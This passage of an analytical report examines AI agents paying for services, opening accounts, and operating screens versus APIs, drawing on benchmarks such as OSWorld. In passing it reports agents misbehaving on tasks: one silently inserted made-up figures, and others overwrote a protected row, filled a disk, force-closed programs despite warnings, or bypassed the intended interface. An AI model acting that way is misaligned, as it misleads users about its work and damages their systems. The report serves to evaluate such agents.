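AP2 has even less of a record. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment was available. Google's wider standard for shopping by agents, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), includes AP2 mandates as an optional extension in its August 2026 version. The extension is active only where both the seller and the shopping platform support it. Forrester adds that Alipay, the Chinese payment service, has launched a protocol that supports purchases in the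 Qwen app. Forrester also describes American consumers' interest in letting agents buy for them as lukewarm but growing.

### Renting a server with one request

Cloud computing is much better evidence of software spending real money. Amazon began renting out servers through an API in 2006. A customer can now rent one by typing a command, or a program can send the same request:

```
aws ec2 run-instances --image-id ami-0a1b2c
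    --instance-type m7i.large --count 1
```

The command specifies the software to install, the size of the server and how many to rent. Amazon's computers check the caller's credential and the account's limits, start the server and return its identifier. Amazon then charges by the second until a person or program shuts the server down. Changing the `1` to `20` rents twenty servers, if the account's limits allow it.

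The program can also decide how many servers to rent. This is called autoscaling, and it is useful for a website that is busy at noon and quiet at night. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, uses this formula:

desired = ⌈current × measured load / target load⌉

The brackets mean "round up to the next whole number". Suppose a website runs on 10 machines working at 80 per cent of their capacity, and its operator wants them at 50 per cent. The formula gives 10 × 80 / 50 = 16, so the system adds six machines, which brings the load on each down to 50 per cent. If the load later drops to 20 per cent, the formula gives 16 × 20 / 50 = 6.4, which rounds up to 7, and the system removes nine machines.

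The formula counts copies of a program, not machines, and Kubernetes normally recalculates it every 15 seconds. If each copy needs its own machine, a companion program called a cluster autoscaler requests more machines from the cloud company. At an illustrative price of 10 cents an hour each, the six extra machines cost 60 cents an hour, or $14.40 if the load stays high for a day.

This is an economic action, yet the software behind it uses only a count and two percentages. If a fault or an attack floods the website with useless requests, the software rents machines to handle those too. The operator's main protection is a maximum number of copies, which the operator must set in advance.

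### Opening an account from the command line

Amazon will rent a server to any program with a valid credential, but someone has to open an account and get the credential first. A person usually did this on a website, by filling in a form and entering a card number, so it was plausible that an agent would need to use a graphical interface for this step.

Some providers now offer a programmatic route for this step too. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that coding agents could use Stripe Projects, a command-line service in open beta, to open Cloudflare accounts, buy domains and put applications online.

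The user installs Stripe's command-line software, signs in and asks the agent to build something, such as a website for a bakery. The agent runs `stripe projects catalog`, which returns a list of available services. It then runs `stripe projects add cloudflare/registrar:domain` to get a web address. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account in the user's name if they don't already have one. Cloudflare then returns a credential, which the agent uses to put the site online.

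Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider, so an agent that used ten providers could spend $1,000 a month. Stripe promotes the service with endorsements from other suppliers, including Neon, a database company, and PostHog, which makes tools for software developers.

A person still has to sign in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and add a payment method if there isn't one. A user who already has a Cloudflare account must also grant the agent access to it. Cloudflare says everything else can happen without a person, but its announcement is also an advertisement and gives no usage figures.

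Stripe has gone further for testing by letting a coding agent create an anonymous "sandbox" without registering for an account. The sandbox is a practice version of Stripe's payment system with working API keys. It doesn't move real money, though, and a business still needs a Stripe account to take real payments.

Agents can now open accounts at these companies because the providers changed their services. The agents didn't have to get better at using sign-up pages. A provider that wants agents as customers can admit them through an API and choose which checks to keep.

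### What an agent can buy without a screen

Skill with graphical interfaces fails the stricter test for new kinds of act, because programs can buy, sell, pay, rent and hire without it. Software can buy a domain, rent a server and pay for a report from a wallet. It can also sell, as the data service in the x402 example does when it delivers a report and collects one cent with no person on either side. Software can hire people through RentAHuman's API.

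These sellers are hand-picked, and most are technology companies whose customers are programmers. The number of sellers an agent can buy from matters a good deal to how useful it can be, but it doesn't change the kind of act the agent performs when it buys from one.

An agent using only APIs still can't complete every purchase, because some steps require a person, such as accepting the terms of a new account, supplying the first card or confirming the payer's identity to a bank. An agent that can operate a screen may be able to tick the box that accepts the terms, but that doesn't settle whether it has the authority to accept them or can pass an identity check. These steps tend to come at the beginning. Once the manager has saved a card or approved a mandate, an agent can often make many purchases before anyone has to intervene again.

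Other purchases fail because the seller has no API or hasn't adopted a protocol that the agent can use. The stationery shop, the office's caterer and the local printer may sell only through their websites. Even if the agent has enough money and the manager has clearly authorised the order, the agent can't pay through a protocol that the seller hasn't adopted. A computer-use agent might still be able to buy from all three through their websites.

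## How an agent operates a screen, and how well

An agent ordering from the stationery shop's website has to repeat one short cycle perhaps thirty times without losing track of what it is buying. Reaching a service this way is of little use unless the agent can finish the job.

### From screenshot to click

The agent's harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, together with the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model works out what the screen shows and replies with an action in text. To change the quantity of paper from one box to two, it might write:

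```
click(x=812, y=436)
press("ctrl+a")
type("2")
```

The first line gives a screen position in pixels, the second selects the old number and the third replaces it. The harness converts these lines into mouse and keyboard signals, waits for the page to respond and takes another screenshot. If the field still shows 1 in the new screenshot, the model can detect the error and try again.

Some harnesses supply the accessibility tree, alongside the screenshot or in place of it. Its entry for the same field might read `number field "Quantity", value 1`, so the model doesn't have to estimate where the field is. But the tree depends on how well the developer labelled the page, and it may leave out a chart or an image.

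The cycle can fail if the model misreads the screen, for example by mistaking the basket page for an order confirmation. A screenshot covers only the visible part of a page, so the model won't see a notice further down about a three-week delivery time unless it scrolls. By the thirtieth step it may have lost track of an instruction to spend no more than €50. It may also stop after clicking the last button, without checking that an order number has appeared.

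The screen can also change while the model is thinking. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, includes a hotel booking page with a moving pop-up, which a person would follow with the mouse. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks.

### Fixed scripts came first

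Software operated screens long before AI models could. In robotic process automation (RPA), a developer writes or records a fixed script: open the accounts program, copy the amount from the spreadsheet into the "Total" field, press "Save", move to the next row. Companies use these scripts to transfer records between old programs that have no API. A script can repeat its steps thousands of times without skipping one, and each run costs very little.

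However, the developer has to foresee every screen. If a redesign moves the "Total" field to another page, the script stops or types the amount into the wrong field. Even if nothing ever changes, a script that takes three working days to build and saves five minutes per run has to run 288 times to save as much time as it took to build. A company might therefore write a script for its invoices but not for ordering paper from a shop it uses twice a year.

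A computer-use agent can take an instruction in ordinary language and attempt it on a page that nobody has written a script for. That makes it worth automating rare tasks, which make up most of the long tail.

An agent is less predictable than a script. When OpenAI tested its first computer-use agent in January 2025, it asked the agent to find a London theatre venue for 150 people. The agent succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the request included the hours and a suggestion to check the site's filters, but in only 3 of 10 without those details. On a task in a text editor unlike those in its training, it succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts.

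With RPA, a script that had an employee's password could already press the buttons on a supplier's website. If agents mark a threshold, it is because they can do this without being prepared for each screen.

### Two-minute tasks

The standard measure of this ability is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 computer tasks. Each task starts with certain files and programs already open. When the agent finishes, a program checks the result, such as a saved document, and in most cases marks it as a pass or a fail.

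The median task takes a person about two minutes, and the research group Epoch AI found that only about 12 per cent of tasks need more than 20 steps. In one short task, the agent has to fill the background of an image with green and leave the object in front unchanged. One of the longer tasks, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104 steps.

People completed 72.4 per cent of the tasks in the original study. The table below shows agents' progress since then. Its later scores come from the official results, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces.

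| Date | Agent | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best model in the original study | 12.2% | Original tasks |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Original tasks; OpenAI's own test |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | Repaired tasks; could also run code |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 | 72.6% | Could also run code; chose among ten attempts |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | Screen only |
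| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% | Could also run code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Screen only |

Claude Fable 5's 86.0 per cent is the better measure of screen skill, because agents that can run code may do part of a task without clicking anything. The scores developers report themselves are barely higher. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists 86.1 per cent for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

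The table joins two versions of the test. In *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab, the team behind OSWorld, describes fixing around 300 reported problems, including ambiguous instructions and checking programs that rejected correct answers. OpenAI's agent scored 38.1 per cent in OpenAI's own test, but about 31 per cent when XLANG Lab ran it on the repaired version. The human figure still comes from the original study. These changes are far too small to explain a rise from 12 to 86 per cent, but the date on which agents overtook people is less certain than the table suggests.

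The repairs also removed some obstacles an agent would meet on the live web. Shopping sites had blocked agents as robots, a car rental company had added a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out), and an internet speed test had deleted the export button that one task required. XLANG Lab routed some traffic through other addresses and replaced the heavily protected ticket seller SeatGeek with a similar site. These changes made the scores a fairer measure of the agents, but a site's owner can restore such obstacles at any time.

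### Jobs that take an hour or more

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a much harder test. Its 108 tasks each take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as tasks in the original. XLANG Lab built 31 websites for it, including email, banking and team chat, because real sites can block agents or change. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent works, and in some, the agent can ask a simulated user questions.

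In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, fill in an old-fashioned form, and match receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account. It must also find the employee's details in an earlier claim, respond to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about records that don't agree.

The benchmark scores both full and partial completion. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, while full completion requires all of them. At launch the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8 per cent, at a cost of about $72 per task. On the tasks it didn't complete, it therefore earned about 43 per cent of the points on average. Partly correct work, such as an expense claim with errors, may be a useful draft,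 but someone still has to find the errors.

Longer tasks were harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

Task length doesn't fully explain what agents find hard, though. An agent may never manage to close a moving pop-up, for example, which takes a person a second. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that agents' success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the task takes a person. But on OSWorld 2.0, only 11 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy for agents, and 44 per cent were hard. These figures average five models, some much weaker than the leaders, so they probably understate what the best agents could do.

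### What goes wrong on long tasks

OSWorld 2.0 examined the agents' recorded steps and concluded that basic GUI control was not the main problem. Agents more often dropped a requirement, missed information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it.

A purchase-order task shows how this happens. While the agent reads one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. An agent that has already formed a plan often carries on with it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed an approval for a Salesforce purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Agents also spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

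But this doesn't show that agents have mastered the GUI, because some of them avoided it. GPT-5.5 put 78 per cent of its effort into code, APIs and files, so it had fewer chances to misclick. Claude Opus 4.7 is better evidence, since it split its effort about equally between the screen and these other methods.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) offers some contrary evidence from more than 300 tasks divided into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 per cent on it, compared with 83.4 per cent on OSWorld, and click mistakes were among the main failures across the models tested. So poor clicking still lowers agents' scores on short tasks, while on long ones it matters less than losing track of the job.

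Changing the information a model receives may also help a great deal. *StateAct* describes a system that reads a program's internal state before looking at the screen. The system raised a fairly small model's score on the repaired OSWorld from 66.9 to 81.1 per cent. Its developers infer that computer use is "an agent reasoning problem", not only a vision problem. But the result fits about as well with vision being the main obstacle, because a model that can read the state directly has less need to interpret pictures.

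Some agents cause damage while working on a task. One found that the computer had about 398 MB free, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Another repeatedly forced an office program to close despite its warnings about recovering documents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 runs. A check of the finished file might not reveal any of this.

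### Scores since the launch

Agents have improved quickly on OSWorld 2.0, but it is hard to tell by how much. Snorkel AI, which publishes an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, is a data company that helped develop the benchmark. Steel.dev's collection of results includes some from the AI companies.

| Agent | Completed in full | Partial score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | OSWorld 2.0 team, at launch |
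| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, same settings | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular's Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks |

Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same settings, with full-completion rates almost 13 percentage points apart, and doesn't explain the difference. The benchmark's August release changed both tasks and grading, which may explain part of the gap. In any case, a difference of a few points between rival models means very little. Full completion has probably risen from about a fifth of tasks to between a third and a half.

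The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completes fewer tasks. OpenAI's headline figure of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, not the share of tasks it completes.

In OpenAI's simulation of response times, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, 47 per cent less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A person typically needs 1.6 hours, although Astra's figure covers only part of the benchmark.

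### What counts as competence

The claim that an agent "can use a computer" is well supported if it means the agent can usually complete a short task in a common program. The same is true on phones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes specialised agents as having reached a "saturation point" on the simpler tasks in AndroidWorld, a widely used test.

An employer would also want to know whether the agent succeeds every time. Claude Fable 5's score can't show this because it comes from a single run. An agent that always completes the same 86 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest would get about the same score as one with an 86 per cent chance of completing each task. The employer could rely on the first agent for any job it had already passed, but the second would complete ten jobs in a row only about 22 per cent of the time. Real agents seem to fall between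 these extremes. With GPT-5, Agent S3's score rose from 62.6 to 69.9 per cent when it could choose among ten attempts, so chance caused at least some of its failures.

Success in familiar programs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. OSWorld tests agents on popular software such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP, and its tasks have been public since 2024. XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success in 2025 mainly to training on large collections of recorded human sessions. Few such recordings are likely to exist for a regional insurer's claims system or a printer's order form. OSWorld 2.0 uses custom-built websites and more specialised programs, but its tasks are also much longer, so its low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar software.

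How much skill an agent needs depends on which threshold is meant. To sharply increase the amount of finished work, agents must complete long jobs or repeat short ones reliably. Weakening a provider's control takes much less skill, because an agent that would fail at an hour-long expense claim may still manage a two-minute order from a shop that refuses it an API key.

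## The same tasks done by screen and by API

An agent that completes a job on the screen may only be doing slowly what it could have done through an API. Several research groups have tested this by giving agents the same tasks by both routes. A fair test keeps the goal, the starting files and the check of the result the same, and ideally uses the same model each time. Few tests meet all these conditions, and most compare the GUI with typed commands and scripts on one computer, not with the API of an online service.

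### 440 tasks in desktop programs

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most tightly controlled comparison. It uses 440 tasks in 18 programs, including the audio editor Audacity, the diagram editor draw.io, LibreOffice and Chrome. One task is to add three tracks to an empty Audacity project, name them Drums, Bass and Synth from top to bottom, and save the project. The instruction describes only the result, and a checking program inspects the saved project in the same way whichever interface the agent used.

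The GUI agents received screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The CLI agents had to use command-line tools from CLI-Anything, the Hong Kong project that maps a program's buttons to typed commands. They could explore through a terminal but not use it to edit files directly. Zhou and colleagues set these limits in the agents' prompts, so the comparison depends on whether the agents followed them.

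The best GUI agent, GPT-5.4, passed every check on 59.1 per cent of the tasks. The best CLI agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed every check on 48.2 per cent, but it was not tested on the GUI version. The 11-point gap between these two models understates the GUI's lead in this test. GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3 per cent of the tasks through the CLI, and two Claude models also did about half as well there as on the GUI.

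Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed command-line (CLI) runs and attributed 93.8 per cent of them to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. In one task, agents had to add four chapter labels to an audiobook project. The GUI agents added them through Audacity's menus, but the CLI agents had no command that reliably created a label track and often left the project unchanged. The CLI agents did better on a four-page diagram with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. They created each item with a command, while the GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram still missing.

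Zhou and colleagues then estimated how much better the CLI agents would do with complete tools. They found that the existing tools could reliably satisfy only 37.6 per cent of the individual checks that decide whether a task is finished. They had GPT-5.5 study the checking programs and repair the tools until every check was within reach. With the repaired tools, the CLI agent passed 69.3 per cent of the tasks, ten points more than the best GUI agent.

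This is an upper bound, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because the repairs drew on the code that marks the answers. A developer who didn't know the tests would probably leave some gaps. The repairs also helped some tasks much more than others. Success in the reference programs Obsidian and Zotero rose from 22.4 to 81.6 per cent, but it fell slightly on spreadsheets and text documents and stayed at 35.3 per cent (6 of 17) on web tasks. The best GUI agent completed 88.2 per cent of the web tasks (15 of 17), which is a large gap, though the sample is small.

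The GUI agents also received help, though much less. For 176 tasks, Zhou and colleagues added directions such as which menu to open and which button to press. The success rate rose from 59.7 to 60.2 per cent, about one more task, while the average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. The directions saved the agents some searching, but they still had to find each control and complete a long series of clicks without a mistake.

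Programs usually have a button for everything their users need, so when a GUI agent fails, it is mostly in carrying out the task. A command is easier to execute, but somebody has to write it first. This would explain why the best GUI agent's scores stayed between 43 and 88 per cent across the twelve kinds of work, while the best CLI agent's ranged from 10 per cent in a graphics debugger to 100 per cent in a game engine.

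### Agents that write their own scripts

Few people would restrict an agent so tightly in practice. A coding agent such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code can write a short program to edit a document's underlying file directly, even if nobody has prepared a command for that.

Epoch AI judged that about 15 per cent of OSWorld's short computer tasks need only a terminal. In some of these, the user asks for the command line, for example to force a frozen word processor to quit. Others look like GUI tasks but have a terminal shortcut. For example, a single command installs an extension in the code editor VS Code.

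In about another 30 per cent of tasks, scripts can replace much of the clicking. One task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest. One Epoch researcher classified all the tasks and a colleague checked a random sample, so these percentages are informed judgements rather than trial results.

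*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a post on Bowen Wang's blog, reports a trial in which coding agents worked inside OSWorld's test machines with the ordinary task instructions and no special tools for controlling the GUI. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0 per cent of the tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 49.9 per cent. When working through the screen, the same models score 78.7 and 78.0 per cent respectively.

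Both coding agents therefore completed somewhat more than the 45 per cent of tasks that Epoch AI had marked as suitable for scripts. Part of the difference may come from the about 8 per cent of OSWorld's tasks that are impossible by design, which an agent passes by reporting that they can't be done.

The post also gives audited scores of 71.8 per cent for Codex and 68.5 per cent for Claude Code, which would put both within ten points of the screen agents. Codex's rise amounts to some 63 tasks in a run of about 355. If an auditor credits correct work that the automatic check had rejected, the agent did better than its raw score. If the auditor removes tasks that make little sense without a screen, the test became easier and the agent did no better. The post gives no audited figure for the screen agents, some of whose failures may also have been mistakes by the checker. The raw scores are therefore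 safer to compare, although they may understate the coding agents' performance.

A third test had one model try the same tasks by each route, with few restrictions. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 desktop tasks with programs to check them, and compares the routes on 343 of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0 per cent on the screen and 67.2 per cent with CLI-Anything's tools, a terminal and Python. The difference is about 20 tasks. A simple calculation that treats every run as independent suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

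Setting each model against itself gives a clearer picture than comparing the best agents of each kind:

| Test | Model | Screen | Programmatic route | What the programmatic agent could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | Prepared commands only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | Prepared commands only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | Prepared commands only |
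| Wei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% | Prepared commands, scripts and files |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% (71.8% audited) | A coding agent's usual tools |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% (68.5% audited) | A coding agent's usual tools |

Agents scored higher by screen in every row. Sonnet 4.6 scored 24 points lower than it did by screen when it had only prepared commands, and 6 points lower when it could also write scripts and edit files. The two tests used different selections of tasks, so freedom to write code may not explain the whole change, but the smaller gap fits with what Zhou and colleagues found about missing commands. The results also aren't fully independent, because several of the same researchers worked on both tests and Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks from *OpenComputer*.

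All three sets of tasks also started out as work for GUI agents. Zhou and colleagues rewrote their task instructions and dropped tasks that suited only the screen or only the API, which should have removed some of the bias toward GUIs. The OSWorld team had no reason to make such changes.

### The same functions on both routes

If missing commands explain most of the gap, the gap should nearly vanish when the GUI and the API offer exactly the same functions. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) could test this in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* because they wrote the software themselves. They are mainly interested in robotics, and argue that an agent that can operate a screen could also act in physical space if a program showed it the surroundings and gave it controls. They built four such programs for research competitions, then gave the same model the same operations as buttons and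 as text commands. Each row of the table has its own scoring method, with a maximum of 100.

| What the agent had to do | API | GUI |
|---|---|---|
| Find its way through a 3D building from a description | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Mark the part of an object to use, such as a drawer handle | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark the moving objects in a video that fit a description | 95.8 | 94.6 |

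The screen and API scores never differ by more than four points, and each route scores higher on two of the four tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if the interface made no difference to the model's success. However, four tasks is a small sample, the tasks use only subsets of the competitions' practice data, and the scores are given without margins of error.

The tasks also favour the GUI because Aggarwal and Welleck designed the screens for an agent to use, with no cookie notices, moving pop-ups or menus left over from an earlier version. A supplier's ordering page is much less convenient for an agent. The result shows that an agent can work by clicking without losing much accuracy, but not that it can do so on the websites where people buy things.

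They point to other evidence that the routes are converging. They had earlier found that the advantage of having an API shrank from one generation of Claude models to the next. They also cite NeoCognition's ApprenticeBench test, in which they say the strongest agents did at least as well through GUIs as through APIs.

### Long lists and mixed methods

Some tasks are inherently easier by one route. Suppose the office manager wants the ten largest orders from a list of two thousand. A script sorts the list and prints the top ten. If the interface has no sort button, a GUI agent has to scroll through the list one screen at a time and remember the largest orders so far.

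*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared command-line (CLI) agents with graphical (GUI) agents on 45 phone tasks, chosen because commands should have the advantage. All three CLI agents beat all three GUI agents, averaging 10.7 steps against 18.6. The CLI agents led by about 52 percentage points on tasks that required adding up or ranking many items, and by about 41 points on tasks that required filtering items by several conditions. No GUI agent completed more than 11 per cent of the tasks that moved between apps, apparently because each screenshot shows only one app and the agent loses track of the others.

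The way the tasks were selected guarantees part of this result, and the choice of models probably adds to it. The GUI agents were fairly small open models, while at least one CLI agent ran on GPT-5.3 Codex, a large commercial model from OpenAI. The test is better evidence of which tasks suit commands than of how much commands outperform graphical interfaces.

An agent can also switch between routes in the middle of a task. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which describes a training environment for such agents, gives an example from OSWorld. The user wants VS Code to keep the cursor in the debugging window when a program pauses. An agent with both routes used 12 GUI actions to find the relevant setting, then 5 commands to write it into the settings file and confirm that it had been saved. An agent limited to the GUI used all 60 of its permitted actions searching and clicking through the settings pages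 without making the change.

That is a single case, picked by people who want to show that mixing works, but there is some broader support from tests on websites. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Browsing*, which tried agents on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites. Agents that could call the sites' APIs did better than agents that could only browse, and agents that could do both did best. The models in that study are old, and GUI skill has improved greatly since, but there is no obvious reason why this would stop an agent from benefiting from an API when a site offers one.

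### What agents choose when they can choose

Agents that can use either a screen or code to do a task tend to write code. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 jobs, including checking attendance data, analysing shares, designing a logo and building a company's web page. They hired three experienced freelancers for each job and let them use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent for programmers. All of them could click and type on a screen and run programs.

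People moved between Excel, PowerPoint and design software, while the agents worked through code 93.8 per cent of the time, even for visual work. To design the web page, one version of OpenHands drew a picture with a Python graphics library and the other wrote HTML. Wang and colleagues think this habit is understandable in fields such as engineering, where a model has seen a lot of code in training, but they found it just as clearly in slide-making and graphic design.

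GPT-5.5, a later model, still used code heavily on OSWorld 2.0. Epoch AI even saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for spreadsheets in a test that gave it no tool for running code.

A preference for code doesn't show that code gives better results. The agents' success rates in Wang and colleagues' study were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's, and some failures came from avoiding visual work. One agent could not read the amounts on scanned bills, so it put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Agents also neglected the appearance of documents, which people see as they work but an agent running a script does not. Better vision has probably reduced such errors since 2025, though the study can't show by how much.

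The preference suggests that screen skill is less central to computer-use agents' work than their name implies. When these agents can use either the GUI or scripts, they often use the GUI to find out what is on the machine and to do whatever they can't script.

### Time and money

Commands were faster than the screen in every test that timed both routes. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the best GUI agent averaged 456 seconds per task and the best CLI agent averaged 188. With the repaired tools, the CLI agent finished many more tasks and took 163 seconds, so its speed did not come simply from giving up early. Wei and colleagues found a larger difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took 622 seconds on the screen and 141 with commands and scripts.

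The model and its harness can matter almost as much as whether the agent uses the screen or an API. Using the screen for the same tasks, GPT-5.4 took 288 seconds to Sonnet 4.6's 622 and succeeded slightly more often. Wei and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often combined several clicks and keystrokes in one step and did not write out long reasoning before acting. Over their full set of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 19.0 steps of 16.5 seconds each, or a little over five minutes, while Sonnet 4.6 averaged 31.5 steps of 20.8 seconds, or nearly eleven minutes.

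Cost is harder to compare. AI companies charge for a model's work by the token, a small unit of text or image data, and screenshots use a lot of them. At each step, the harness typically sends the model the new screenshot and the earlier ones too, so that the model remembers what it has done. If each screenshot takes *s* tokens and the task takes *n* steps, the total is

*s* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

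If each screenshot takes 1,500 tokens, an illustrative figure, an agent that orders paper in 30 steps uses about 700,000 tokens. Halving the number of steps cuts the total to about a quarter. An agent that reads 10,000 tokens of API documentation and sends one request uses little more than 10,000.

Developers can reduce the difference in cost. Aggarwal and Welleck's harness discards the ten oldest screenshots whenever twenty have accumulated, and many AI companies charge less for material that the model has already processed. Even so, the ratio in the title of a Hacker News discussion, *Computer Use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs*, is plausible for a job that an API can do in one or two calls. It would be a poor estimate for a long job in which the CLI agent also has to take dozens of steps, read the results and correct its mistakes.

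Whether the difference matters depends on how often the job comes up. Few managers would notice if an unattended paper order took ten minutes instead of two. But if a company processed a thousand invoices a month at Sonnet 4.6's speeds, using the screen instead of the API would add about 134 hours of running time. That would be a good reason to pay a developer to connect the API, if one existed.

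An agent that uses the screen can also cost less than a person. The freelancers in Wang and colleagues' study charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model. Those agents worked mainly through code and often failed, so these figures can't be applied to GUI agents. But an employer with no API to use would still compare the roughly $72 per task that Claude Opus 4.8 cost on OSWorld 2.0 with an employee's wages, not with the price of an API call.

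### Files that a real service would not hand over

Programmatic agents did well in these tests partly because the work was on the test machine. A LibreOffice spreadsheet, for example, is a file that an agent with a terminal can edit without needing anyone to grant it access. The checker accepts the saved file if it is correct, even if the agent never used LibreOffice.

An order at the stationery shop is a record on the shop's own computers, and a script can add one only if the shop accepts the request. So Epoch AI's finding that scripts can do much of the work in about 45 per cent of OSWorld tasks doesn't mean that agents could do without the screen at 45 per cent of companies. An outsider also couldn't supply a bank's missing commands the way Zhou and colleagues supplied Audacity's.

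The selection of tasks shifts the results in the same direction. Researchers can compare the two routes only on tasks that an agent can do by both. Wei and colleagues removed 19 of their 33 programs, and with them 657 of their 1,000 tasks, because the work was unsuitable for a command line. Zhou and colleagues included only programs for which CLI-Anything already had tools.

Within those limits, the evidence is fairly clear that when a program offers the same functions by both routes, a capable agent completes about as many tasks by either, and commands usually save time. For such programs, learning to use the GUI would add little to how much work an agent can finish. Any large increase would have to come from services that an agent can reach only through the screen, which these comparisons exclude by design.

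## What APIs leave out, and what the gaps do to whole jobs

A service can publish an API and still offer many of its functions only through its graphical interface. A project management tool, for example, might let programs create and edit tasks but show its workload chart only to people who log in. An agent limited to the API could do most of a job that requires the chart but couldn't finish it.

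### 1,299 functions in 30 products

In *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, Peng (2026) measured how common such gaps are in 30 well-known products, six each from creative, productivity, developer, business and open-source software. A language model listed each product's functions from its feature pages and help documents, and a human reviewer corrected the lists. A function had to be something a user would want for its own sake, so exporting a video counted, but clicking the export button did not. The final lists contained 1,299 functions, about 43 per product.

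Peng then searched for an official, documented way for a program to perform each function, such as an API request, an MCP tool or a typed command. Software that clicks through the GUI didn't count, and neither did unofficial connectors. Each function got an accessibility score from 0 to 3:

| Score | What a program can do | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the function exists only on the screen | 156 | 12.0% |
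| 1 | Part of the function, such as reading data but not changing it | 214 | 16.5% |
| 2 or 3 | All of it; a 3 also means that the program can retry safely and verify the result | 929 | 71.5% |

Callable coverage is the share of functions that score 2 or 3, so it was 71.5 per cent for the whole sample.

Peng also published a broader readiness score, which is easy to mistake for coverage. It adds two more ratings from 0 to 3, one for how easily an agent can find and understand the right call and one for safeguards such as limited permissions and human confirmation. The score is the total divided by nine, averaged over a product's functions. It ranged from 0.79 for the code-hosting service GitHub to 0.04 for the video editor CapCut, with a median of 0.55.

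The readiness score depends on more than how much of a product programs can use, so GitHub's 0.79 doesn't mean that they can use 79 per cent of it. A product that scored 2 on every rating for every function would have complete callable coverage but a readiness score of 0.67. The 3D program Blender scores 0.40 even though its Python interface covers nearly all its features, because that interface has no way to restrict what a script may do. CapCut's low score does reflect a lack of access, since its platform for outside developers has no equivalent of the main editing functions.

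### What stays on the screen

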